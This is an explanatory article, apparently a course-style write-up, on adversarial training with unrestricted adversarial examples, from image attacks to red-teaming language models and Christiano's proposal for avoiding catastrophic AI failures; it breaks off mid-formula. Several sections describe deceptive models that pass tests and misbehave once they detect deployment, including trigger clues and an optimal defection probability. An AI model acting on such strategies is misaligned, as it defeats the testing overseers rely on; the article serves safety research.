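# Adversarial training with unrestricted adversarial examples, and whether adversaries can generate realistic inputs

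## Adversarial examples, from small changes to any input

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model, the *target model*, more reliable by searching for inputs on which it goes wrong and training it on them. An *adversary* searches for inputs on which the target behaves badly, and a *judge* decides whether the target's behaviour on each input was unacceptable. The adversary and the judge can each be a person, a program or another model. If the behaviour was unacceptable, the input is added to the target's training data together with the right behaviour. The target trains on these additions, and the adversary starts again on the new version.

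Researchers first developed adversarial training on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The adversary could make only small changes to pictures whose class was already known, and the inputs it found are called *restricted* adversarial examples. An *unrestricted* adversarial example is any input that causes bad behaviour, whether or not it resembles known data. The unrestricted kind interests people who work on the safety of advanced AI because the failures that worry them, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a piece of work, need not involve slightly altered copies of old data. BlueDot's *Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight*, a unit of an AI safety course, states that training on unrestricted examples assumes adversaries can generate realistic inputs, even for complex real-world tasks.

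### Small changes to a known image

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled it a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted the pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprint the picture.

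The recipe behind it, the *fast gradient sign method*, reuses the ordinary machinery of training. To train a network, one computes how the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights so that the loss falls. The fast gradient sign method holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes the loss rise:

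$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes matter because they add up. Take a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so steps of 0.007 shift the output by roughly $1{,}050m$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In a test on handwritten digits, networks trained on images with random noise still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial images. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. This contrast is the original argument for using an adversary, since random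 sampling almost never finds the inputs that a directed search finds immediately.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave restricted adversarial training its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the formula's inner maximum, the adversary takes an image $x$ with label $y$ from the data $D$ and picks the change $\delta$ that makes the loss highest without moving any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The images within this limit form a "ball" of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. Training then adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst losses as low as possible. The fast gradient sign method approximates the inner maximum in one step. Mądry and colleagues instead took many smaller steps and pulled the image back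 into the ball whenever a step carried it outside, a procedure called projected gradient descent. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They could not rule out isolated points with higher loss, but gradient-based search seems to come close to the highest loss within the ball.

Even so, progress has been slow. The 2017 network kept 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines 186 hardened classifiers from a public catalogue. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% on unaltered images for the best ordinary classifier. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues,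 2024) extrapolates from many training runs to predict that robustness on this task will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

They also showed the attacked images to people in a small study, and people's accuracy levelled off near 90% too. In roughly a tenth of cases, the altered picture no longer fitted its label; one "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse. The formula assumes that the original image's label $y$ still holds for $x+\delta$, but nobody checks this. Goodfellow and colleagues had described this as a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". The shortcut mostly works for small $\epsilon$ and requires no new labels.

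### What the ball leaves out

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote down what remains when the ball goes. Let $f$ be the classifier and let $o$ be an oracle, in practice a group of people, that gives the true label of any image in the set $\mathcal{O}$ of legitimate images. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then simply

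$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

A restricted adversarial example must also lie within $\epsilon$ of some test image that has the same true label and that the classifier classifies correctly.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) estimated that only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images lies in the ball around any test image of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimate proves little by itself, because nearly all possible images are meaningless static. Song and colleagues provided stronger evidence by testing a handwritten-digit classifier that had a mathematical certificate. It guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could cause errors on at most 5.8% of the known digits. They used an image generator to draw new digits from scratch and searched its possible outputs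 for ones that the classifier got wrong. Five people looked at each picture the search returned. For 88.8% of the pictures, the majority saw the digit that the generator was meant to draw, so the classifier was mistaken.

The 5.8% is a share of known digits, while the 88.8% is the share of discovered failures that were genuine. Comparing them still shows the certificate's limits. The certificate remained true throughout, but it covered only small changes to known digits, and the new digits were not made that way.

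Even among small distortions, training a classifier against one kind does not reliably protect it against another. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) describes a classifier that was trained against one distortion and at first became more robust to a second. When it was hardened further against the first, it became less robust to the second, while its robustness to the first stayed about the same.

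Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, put the objection in practical terms. An attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of altering it imperceptibly so that self-driving cars misread it, which is the attack many papers had used to motivate their work. Signs also blow down in the wind, go missing, and appear printed on T-shirts, and a car has to cope with all of this whatever its score inside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues add that the score is an average over the data, giving the probability that a randomly drawn image has an error close by. It doesn't measure how the model handles an ordinary-looking image that is far from every image in the test set.

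This has already happened for image classifiers, and newer generators have made the search easier. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, start from a real photograph and rebuild it with a modern image generator, steering each step towards an image the classifier will get wrong. They use only the classifier's output probabilities and set no limit on how much the pixels may change. With 720 queries per image, they cut the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%.

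Attacks on language models don't have to stay within a ball around an original input. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why image classification needed one. The right answer there depends on the input, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, and researchers had to bound the change to keep the correct label the same. A rule that a chatbot must never help with a bomb applies to every input, so an attacker may use any text, and there is no natural neighbourhood to search within. The paper also describes robustness within the ball as a "*necessary* but *not sufficient*" condition.

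### A judge in place of a label

Brown and colleagues designed a contest for the unrestricted problem in which human judgement replaces the limit on the size of the change. They made the task as easy as they could, asking only whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers receive its full code and weights and may submit any image, which at least three people then inspect. A single image breaks the defence, but only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two things and the classifier has answered with the other. A classifier that always abstained would never lose, so defences must also answer correctly on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days wins the large prize.

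To write this as an objective, let $J(x, f_\theta(x))$ be the judge's verdict on the target's output for input $x$, with 1 for unacceptable and 0 for acceptable, and let $X$ be the set of all possible inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in X} \; J\big(x, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The contest treats the requirement on ordinary pictures as a separate condition. $J$ equals 1 only when the target makes a confident mistake on an unambiguous image. Abstaining scores 0, so the target can be unhelpful without failing.

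The formula no longer includes the label $y$. An unrestricted input has no nearby original from which to copy a label, so a person has to look at each one. For this reason, Brown and colleagues capped every team at ten attacks a day. Restricted training, by comparison, can label hundreds of millions of altered images without anyone looking at them. Work on language models usually uses another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues list several problems with this approach. Many automatic judges count every answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even when its content is harmless. Judges are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. And a defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful outputs that the judge misses.

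The search is also harder. Projected gradient descent comes close to the worst point in the ball within a modest number of steps, but no procedure guarantees this over all of $X$. For text, the adversary cannot even follow a gradient smoothly from one input to the next, because words are discrete.

"Worst case" also needs a new meaning. The restricted objective averages many local worst cases, so it improves by degrees. The maximum over $X$ is either 0 or 1. A target that fails on a single image in a trillion scores the same as one that fails all day, and nobody can compute the maximum anyway. The 90-day rule is a way around this: it replaces "no failure exists" with "capable people who had full access and a reason to try found none". What a training process can actually minimise is weaker still, namely the rate of failure on whatever the adversary produces:

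$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A(\theta)}\Big[J\big(x, f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the distribution of inputs that the adversary generates against a target with weights $\theta$. A low value is evidence about the target only to the extent that the adversary is good.

It matters that $A$ depends on $\theta$ because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, an attack that ignores the target's weights amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, and a defender can train on samples from it. Brown and colleagues showed that stopping particular attacks can mean little. They added random noise to each image and rounded the classifier's outputs to 0 or 1, which completely stopped both of the pixel-changing attacks in the contest's warm-up round, although the classifier had become no better at telling birds from bicycles.

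In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) tested adversarial training on handwritten digits against an adversary that adapts. They tuned an image generator to produce digits that the target classifier misread, added 80,000 of them to the training data, and trained the target until it got almost all of them right. Then they tuned the generator again to fool the retrained target, and repeated this loop. The share of generated digits that the target misread climbed above 80% in each of the first rounds, and it still did thirty rounds later. The target had presumably learned each batch without learning whatever the batches had in common. The experiment covered only one small classifier and one kind of adversary, but it shows that repeating the loop does not guarantee that it will converge.

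### Three senses of "realistic"

When the adversary may submit any input, there must be a criterion for which failures are worth finding. The usual criterion is that the input be "realistic", but that word covers three properties, and an input can have some of them without the others.

An input is *valid* if it belongs to the task and has a clear right answer, *plausible* if it has a real chance of occurring in deployment, and *indistinguishable* if the target cannot tell it apart from inputs from deployment.

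Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. An adversary writes a scenario in which the agent finds an account with no spending limit and, in the same folder, a memo saying that nobody audits it. The input is valid because taking the money would be wrong, and plausible because careless companies do leave such files around. But the agent may well recognise it as a test, since the company is called Acme, every sum is a round number, and the memo is exactly where the agent will read next. In a second case, the agent receives a real invoice, scanned so badly that two readings of the amount are equally good. This input is plausible and indistinguishable because it came from deployment, but it has no clear right answer, so a judge cannot assess the agent's response. In a third case, the adversary forges a perfect invoice from a supplier that the company dropped years before it installed the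 agent. The input is valid, and it is indistinguishable because the agent cannot know that the supplier was dropped, but there is almost no chance that such an invoice will ever arrive.

Research on images measured validity most carefully. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, searched three types of image generator for pictures that classifiers got wrong and had 364 people assess the results. A picture could be invalid (showing no digit at all, for example), or valid but no longer of the class the generator was supposed to draw, in which case the classifier might be right. On handwritten digits, one search with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind most current image tools, returned 87 apparent failures. The assessors agreed that 35 of these were digits and that only 12 were still the intended digit,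 so without human assessment the search would have reported about seven times too many failures. The same type of generator did far better in the corresponding search on photographs of pizza, where all 73 apparent failures were valid and 63 kept their class.

Valid inputs that cause failures also seem to get harder to generate as the target improves. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites Riccio and Tonella's finding that failure-causing inputs are more likely to be invalid when the system under test is good. Results in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) for a robust classifier trained on the bird-or-bicycle pictures are consistent with this. The adversarial versions of bicycles had taken on obvious features of birds, and vice versa. As the easy failures disappear, the search increasingly finds inputs that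 people would also hesitate to classify.

Researchers paid much less attention to whether the inputs were plausible. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in passing that their altered images were "unlikely to occur naturally". This matters little for security work, because an attacker can make such inputs deliberately, but it matters a lot to anyone concerned with how a model will behave in ordinary use, with no attacker.

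Dunn and colleagues tested indistinguishability separately from validity, using human observers. About 80% of their generated digits kept the intended label. They then showed people ten digits and asked which one was generated. People answered wrongly 50% of the time, whereas random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so the generated digits were often recognisably artificial.

When the target is a capable model, inputs must look realistic to the target itself, because a model that recognises a test (researchers call this evaluation awareness) may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. For alignment, a realistic input is therefore one that could occur in real use and that the target cannot distinguish from real use. BlueDot connects the assumption about realistic inputs to a *generator-discriminator gap*, the difference between a model's ability to produce a good example of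 something and its ability to recognise one. If recognising is easier, an adversary no more capable than its target starts at a disadvantage, because it has to write an entire convincing situation and the target needs to detect only one false detail.

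## The proposal to find and train away unacceptable behaviour

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, published an essay, later updated, on how to keep a powerful AI system from ever failing catastrophically. He reasoned that such a system could quickly do irreversible damage, so good average performance on the training data is not enough. The system must not have even a small chance of failing too badly, including on unfamiliar inputs.

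The invoice-paying agent from the previous section might pay a million invoices correctly and, on one more, empty the company's account and alter the records. Its average performance would still be superb, so training that minimises the average loss would barely correct this disastrous worst case, even if the training data included that invoice.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, Ziegler explains that Christiano divides the alignment problem into two difficulties. The first is oversight. People often can't tell whether an action was good by looking at it, so they can't give a useful training signal. The second is avoiding rare catastrophes, which remains difficult even if every action in training gets the right score. Christiano proposed adversarial training as one way to avoid them.

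### Which failures count

Christiano was mainly interested in *malign* failures, in which the system applies its intelligence to doing something actively bad. He distinguished these from *benign* failures, in which the system can't handle a situation and does badly. He did not hope to eliminate every failure, and wrote that this narrower focus was important to his optimism.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy. They call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system doesn't know its outputs will lead to harm. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, for example by releasing systems in stages and keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes.

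Christiano conceded that the line between ordinary errors and unacceptable behaviour isn't always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is an ordinary error, but the search then applies the system's full intelligence to a goal the person doesn't share. Christiano hoped the distinction would be sharper for systems trained to be *corrigible*, meaning that they let their operators correct them or shut them down, but he called this hope "highly speculative".

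To turn the distinction into a training target, Christiano introduced the notion of *acceptable* behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who developed the proposal further at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, quotes two conditions for it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*:

- If the model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy with it.
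- Requiring the model always to behave acceptably doesn't make a hard task much harder.

Broadening the definition of "unacceptable" makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. If it covered only murder, a model could lie to its users and still pass, so developers would have no reason to be happy. If it covered every error, behaving acceptably would be as hard as doing the task perfectly. Christiano illustrates a standard in between with a chess program. Murdering the opponent is clearly unacceptable, and understanding this gets no harder as the program gets better at chess. For a self-driving car, a crash is tragic but acceptable, while deliberately covering it up is unacceptable. Hubinger adds that a model which does nothing interesting also counts as acceptable, much as a classifier could safely abstain in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

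Adversarial training for acceptability targets deception and sabotage. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, even where a single one would be catastrophic, as it might be for a system that runs a power grid. A high average reward doesn't rule out such a mistake either, so preventing it requires another method.

### What a clean test record is worth

The obvious alternative to using an adversary is to run the model on many ordinary inputs and check whether it ever misbehaves. Hubinger worked out how much reassurance this gives under favourable conditions.

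Let $p$ be the probability that the model behaves acceptably on a single use. Assume that all uses, in testing and in deployment, are independent and come from the same distribution. Before any tests, treat every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability of $n$ acceptable trials in a row is $p^n$, so by Bayes' rule the probability density of $p$ after those trials is $(n+1)p^n$, where the factor $n+1$ makes the total equal 1. The probability that the next $m$ uses are all acceptable is therefore

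$$\int_0^1 p^m \,(n+1)\,p^n \, dp = \frac{n+1}{m+n+1}$$

and the probability of at least one failure is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = \frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

If a system behaves acceptably in a million trials, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses, about 50% over the next million and about 99.9% over the next billion. Testing is reassuring only if the trials far outnumber the uses that follow, which is hardly ever true of a popular product.

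The figure for a billion uses depends heavily on the prior, though. A uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that the model never fails. If we give that possibility a prior probability of one half and spread the other half uniformly, the chance of a failure in the next billion uses falls to about one in a million. But a uniform spread treats very low failure rates as very unlikely. If we instead spread the other half evenly over orders of magnitude, from certain failure down to one failure in a trillion uses, the chance is about one in six. A million clean trials can't settle which prior is right, because they are almost as likely with a failure rate of one in a billion as with a rate of zero.

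Hubinger also considered a model that misbehaves on purpose. If it aims to misbehave at least once in deployment, would be exposed by a single failure in testing, and can't tell testing from deployment, its best policy is to behave acceptably with a fixed probability $p$ each time. It chooses $p$ to maximise $p^n(1-p^m)$, the chance of passing all $n$ tests and then misbehaving at least once in $m$ uses. This is largest when $p^m = n/(m+n)$. A model that passes its tests then misbehaves in deployment with probability $m/(m+n)$, almost exactly the earlier result.

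The risk of harm is lower if a single failure is survivable. If $\epsilon$ is the chance of at least one failure in deployment, Hubinger estimates the chance of $d$ or more failures at roughly $\epsilon^d$. With a million test trials and a thousand uses in deployment, a harm that requires two failures has a probability of about one in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a harm that requires only one. This helps very little when deployment is much larger than testing, because $\epsilon$ is then close to 1.

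All these results assume that testing and deployment are alike. Hubinger notes that this seems to require no detectable difference between them, and a deceptive model would be looking for one. Christiano described an agent that predicts whether its current input could possibly appear in training, and behaves unacceptably only when it definitely could not, so no number of training inputs would reveal the problem. The clue can be as simple as the date. For example, a model trained on web text up to some year could behave well until its input shows a later year. The clue can also be something that nobody can yet produce, such as the factors of the 617-digit number RSA-2048.

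An analogy from Christiano shows how selection can make test results even more misleading. Aliens simulate human evolution to get a mathematician, and they give problems to the people they take out of the simulation. After a few generations of keeping only the people who solve whatever they are given, the aliens might conclude that humans always do this. But the humans may be working only because they believe they would otherwise die, and they might behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. The aliens' tests never include such a chance, and an adversary's job is to think of it and put it in a test.

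### Detecting failures and generating them

Christiano's proposal applies the adversarial training loop to catastrophes. If a strong adversary finds no input that leads to one, developers hope that no such input exists. For this to work, the judge must reliably detect unacceptable behaviour when shown an input and the target's output. The adversary must also be able to generate inputs that cause such behaviour.

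Christiano held that detection is the easier of these, because the judge only has to decide whether the target crossed a fairly clear line, not what the best action would have been. His large condition was that the overseer should be significantly smarter than the model in training. He hoped to achieve this through *amplification*, in which a person works with many copies of an AI system and can therefore judge more than the person or a single copy could.

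This condition matters because some unacceptable behaviour doesn't look unacceptable. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. A judge who sees only the answer can't tell this from an honest error, or perhaps from a correct answer. In the chess example, the judge can see when the system crosses the bright line because murder is visible, but to detect subtle sabotage of a computer program, the judge would also need some idea of what the target knew when it wrote the faulty line. Detection is therefore easy only to the extent that developers have made progress on the oversight half of Christiano's division.

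Generating inputs that cause failures is hard even with a perfect judge. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. The 25th failure would then take a little over a year and the 35th about a thousand years, so a thousand times as much computing power would find only ten more failures. He expected "nature", meaning everything the system meets in the real world, to be many times more complex than any training procedure. Nature would then inevitably reveal many types of failure that the adversary can't find. By the same arithmetic, a million times as much exploration would reveal about twenty more failures than the adversary found.

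The doubling time is hypothetical, and nobody has measured one for a real system. The comparison also somewhat overstates how well ordinary use finds catastrophic failures. Ordinary users aren't looking for them, and the image experiments in the previous section showed that a directed search finds in seconds what random sampling almost never finds. A million ordinary uses may therefore find far fewer failures than a million attempts by an adversary. The comparison is fairer when people attack the system deliberately, or when the target itself is waiting for a particular situation, because the target then only has to recognise that situation, while the adversary has to invent it.

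Christiano responded by proposing ways to make the adversary's job easier. Developers can give it access to the target's internal workings, or let the two models share most of their computation so that the adversary can use whatever the target has learned. They can also let it describe a class of inputs (a *pseudo-input*) when it can't produce an actual input.

Christiano also mentioned that adversarial training might converge very slowly or never, but he thought this difficulty much less likely to be fatal. It isn't negligible, since the digit generator that Dunn and colleagues built was still fooling its target after thirty rounds of retraining, on a far simpler task than any he had in mind.

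### Could anyone know that the search was complete?

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind strategy, objected in a comment on the essay that the adversary has to find *all* the ways an agent could fail, because a single missed one could be enough for a catastrophe. He thought it plausible that an adversary with enough additional information could do this, but it seemed very hard to him to give a strong argument that the search had found every potential problem.

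Adversarial training was one of three techniques in the essay, and Shah doubted that the other two could supply the missing argument. One is *verification*, which means proving that no input leads to bad behaviour. A proof needs a formal statement of what counts as bad, and nobody can write that down. Developers could ask an overseer instead, but that is slow and expensive. Shah's intuition was that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model, and that the ratio would get worse in more complex environments. The other technique is *transparency*, which means looking inside the model to see what it is computing. Shah expected this to add some safety but guarantee nothing, since nobody could be sure that the tools had shown every possible failure in an understandable form.

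Christiano replied that the amount of work verification takes depends on what one wants to prove. If the property is easy to satisfy, so that some model very near any given model has it, and the task itself takes up almost all of the model's capacity, then checking the property might add little to the work of training. Shah agreed that the amount of work was not clearly an obstacle. Christiano's reply relies on the second condition for acceptability, since it works only if always behaving acceptably is easy compared with the task.

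On transparency, Christiano argued that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. The parts responsible for a malign failure should therefore already be active during training, where developers can examine them, even if the conditions that trigger the failure never arise there. Shah first read this as a claim that AI systems won't generalise beyond their training data, and found the argument clearer after Christiano explained it.

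Neither reply shows how one would know that an adversary's search was complete. Christiano called all the approaches very difficult and claimed only that he had seen no convincing deal-breaker. He also warned against relying too much on transparency as a source of training data, because many rounds of selection might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. Training a target against an adversary could similarly leave the failures that the adversary can't find.

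The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has tried to do without a complete search. In ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the researchers start from failures so rare that a red team, the people or programs looking for them, can't afford to find even one. They treat the red team as a process $D$ that produces inputs, and ask for

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x))\big)$$

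the probability that the model $M$ gives a catastrophic output, as marked by the checker $C$, on an input $x$ drawn from that process. A red team that has found nothing so far may still have a small chance of success on its next attempt, and the researchers want to estimate that chance without waiting for it to happen. ARC has since described a plan to build an estimator that holds up against adversaries and to train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

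Such an estimator would replace Shah's demand for a complete list of failures with a demand for a trustworthy estimate of the failure rate. The estimate would still apply only to the inputs that $D$ tends to produce. If the red team writes scenarios unlike anything in real use, the failure rate after release could be high even if the estimate is tiny.

### The assumption about realistic inputs

The BlueDot course (formerly AGI Safety Fundamentals, with a curriculum designed by Richard Ngo) treats it as a strong assumption that adversaries can generate realistic inputs "even on complex real-world tasks". It lists this alongside the assumptions of two other proposals for supervising very capable systems.

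In *iterated amplification*, people train a model to imitate what a person can do with the help of several copies of the current model, then repeat the process with the improved model. This relies on task decomposability, the assumption that people can break a hard task into pieces easy enough to supervise. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, which assumes that truthful arguments are more persuasive. BlueDot links this assumption to the gap between telling that an answer is wrong and explaining why, because a debater who can't explain the flaw will struggle to convince the judge.

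Amplification and debate help people assess behaviour on a given input. Adversarial training needs this assessment too, but it also has to supply the input. Developers can therefore combine the methods, for instance by using debate to judge whether the target's behaviour on the adversary's input was acceptable.

It would also be harder to notice that adversaries can't generate realistic inputs than to notice a false assumption behind debate or decomposition. Researchers can test debate on questions whose answers they know by checking how often the truthful side wins, and they can test decomposition by comparing the assembled answer with a known one. But an adversary that can't write realistic inputs finds few or no failures, and so does a good adversary facing a safe target. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure the adversary separately, either by planting known failures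 for it to find or by testing whether its inputs pass for real ones.

Shah and colleagues give adversarial training a smaller role than Christiano did. Google DeepMind's strategy begins with *amplified oversight*, which uses AI systems to help people judge outputs they couldn't judge alone, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work. Developers then train the model on the resulting signal. The next step, *robust training*, widens the range of training inputs, because a model with perfect oversight in training may still behave badly on other inputs. Shah and colleagues concentrate on inputs that cause failures and name three main ways to obtain them: automated adversarial training, online training after deployment, and active learning, in which the model's uncertainty helps to show where more data would be useful.

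Online training does not assume that an adversary can generate realistic inputs, because its inputs come from real use. However, developers can train on a failure only after it has happened. This is tolerable when each failure does little damage and developers can retrain before many more occur. Preventing a failure that does irreversible harm the first time still requires an adversary that can anticipate the situation.

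Shah and colleagues don't promise a worst-case guarantee. They plan for the next several steps in capability, not for arbitrarily capable systems, and they expect some holes to remain in practice. Their second line of defence therefore treats the model like an untrusted insider. It limits what the model can access and uses monitors that pass the most suspicious outputs to more capable and expensive ones. They also discuss arguing that a system is safe because of how its developers trained it, but they write that it is unclear how to show that the training covered enough of the situations the system may encounter in deployment. Shah raised much the same objection about six years earlier in his comment on Christiano's essay, and it still applies to his own company's plan.

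## How one model searches for another's failures

Random pixels or letters almost never form a legitimate input, let alone one that makes a capable model fail. Most adversaries therefore start with a generative model, which has learned from real data to produce plausible inputs, and steer it towards inputs on which the target model fails. Choosing how strongly to steer is a recurring difficulty, because stronger steering finds more failures but makes the inputs less plausible.

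### Searching inside an image generator

Song and colleagues found their misclassified digits by searching over the inputs to a generator, which turns a list of random numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a picture. Every step from the code to the classifier's output is differentiable, so the adversary can compute how each number in $z$ affects that output and adjust the code by gradient descent, much as the fast gradient sign method adjusts pixels. This requires full access to the target classifier.

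An ordinary generator doesn't label the pictures it produces, and the search produces far too many for people to label. Song and colleagues therefore used a generator that takes the desired class $y$ along with the code $z$, so that $g(z,y)$ should be a picture of class $y$. A program can then treat $z$ as a candidate failure whenever the classifier assigns $g(z,y)$ to a class other than $y$.

The search starts from a random code $z^0$ with $m$ numbers, picks a wrong class $y'$, and minimises

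$$\underbrace{-\log f(y' \mid g(z,y))}_{\text{fool the target}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big)}_{\text{stay near the start}} \;\underbrace{-\,\lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y))}_{\text{keep the class}}$$

Here $f$ is the target's confidence in a class, and $c$ is the confidence of an auxiliary classifier that Song and colleagues trained together with the generator. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms. The middle term uses a small ball again, this time around a random latent code, to make the results more varied. Song and colleagues warn that without this term, the search might end at the same picture every time for a given class.

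The weak point is the term meant to keep a picture in its intended class, because it relies on an auxiliary classifier, another neural network that the search can fool. *AT-GAN* (2019) notes that this classifier's agreement doesn't guarantee that a picture looks realistic to people, so people still have to check the results. In the tests against two certified classifiers, people confirmed about 96% of the pictures meant as an 8 but only about half of those meant as a 1. For the digit 1, nearly as many of the apparent failures came from the generator as from the classifier.

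People could also often tell the generated digits from real ones. Shown one of each, they picked out the generated digit about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the failures were specific to the classifier under attack. When Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the confirmed failures, those classifiers got between 77% and 95% of them right. An adversary therefore has to repeat the search for each new target, including a retrained one.

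### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Text does not allow the same smooth search. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model as the adversary instead. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The adversary was Gopher with a different prompt, and the judge was a smaller version they had trained to recognise offensive replies. The adversary wrote opening questions and needed no access to the target's weights. The paper compared four ways of producing the questions.

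In *prompting*, the adversary continues a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million distinct questions produced this way, 3.7% (about 18,000) drew offensive replies. The questions are varied, but the method finds a failure only as often as such questions happen to cause it. If a failure occurs once in ten million questions, half a million samples have a 95% chance of missing it.

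The *few-shot* method improves on this by placing five of the earlier questions in the prompt, so that the adversary writes more like them. The program picks each example with a probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1. A question that scored 1 is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one that scored 0. The method raised the share of offensive replies and kept about the same variety.

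*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the adversary on the questions that had already succeeded. The fine-tuned adversary drew offensive replies about as often as the few-shot method, but with less variety. Fine-tuning also has no training data if prompting found no failures, whereas few-shot sampling can still favour the questions that came closest.

*Reinforcement learning* starts from the fine-tuned adversary. The adversary writes a question, the target answers, and the judge's score becomes the reward, so training makes the adversary more likely to write high-scoring questions. At the most aggressive setting, over 40% of the questions got an offensive reply.

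With a slightly less aggressive setting, the questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. But people and models seem to write different kinds of questions. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from prompting. Developers can learn more about ordinary use from the inoffensive questions.

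### The penalty as a prior for realism

Left to maximise the judge's score alone, the adversary may end up writing a single high-scoring question over and over. To prevent this, Perez and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The same penalty also favours text that the starting model would be likely to write. Let $\pi$ be the adversary's distribution over inputs, $p_0$ that of the base model, and $r(x)$ the judge's expected score for the target's response to $x$. The adversary's training then aims for

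$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[r(x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\log(\pi(x)/p_0(x))]$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In their experiments $p_0$ was the fine-tuned adversary. They weighted the reward by $1-\alpha$ and the penalty by $\alpha$, which corresponds to $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

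The best possible adversary under this objective has a simple form:

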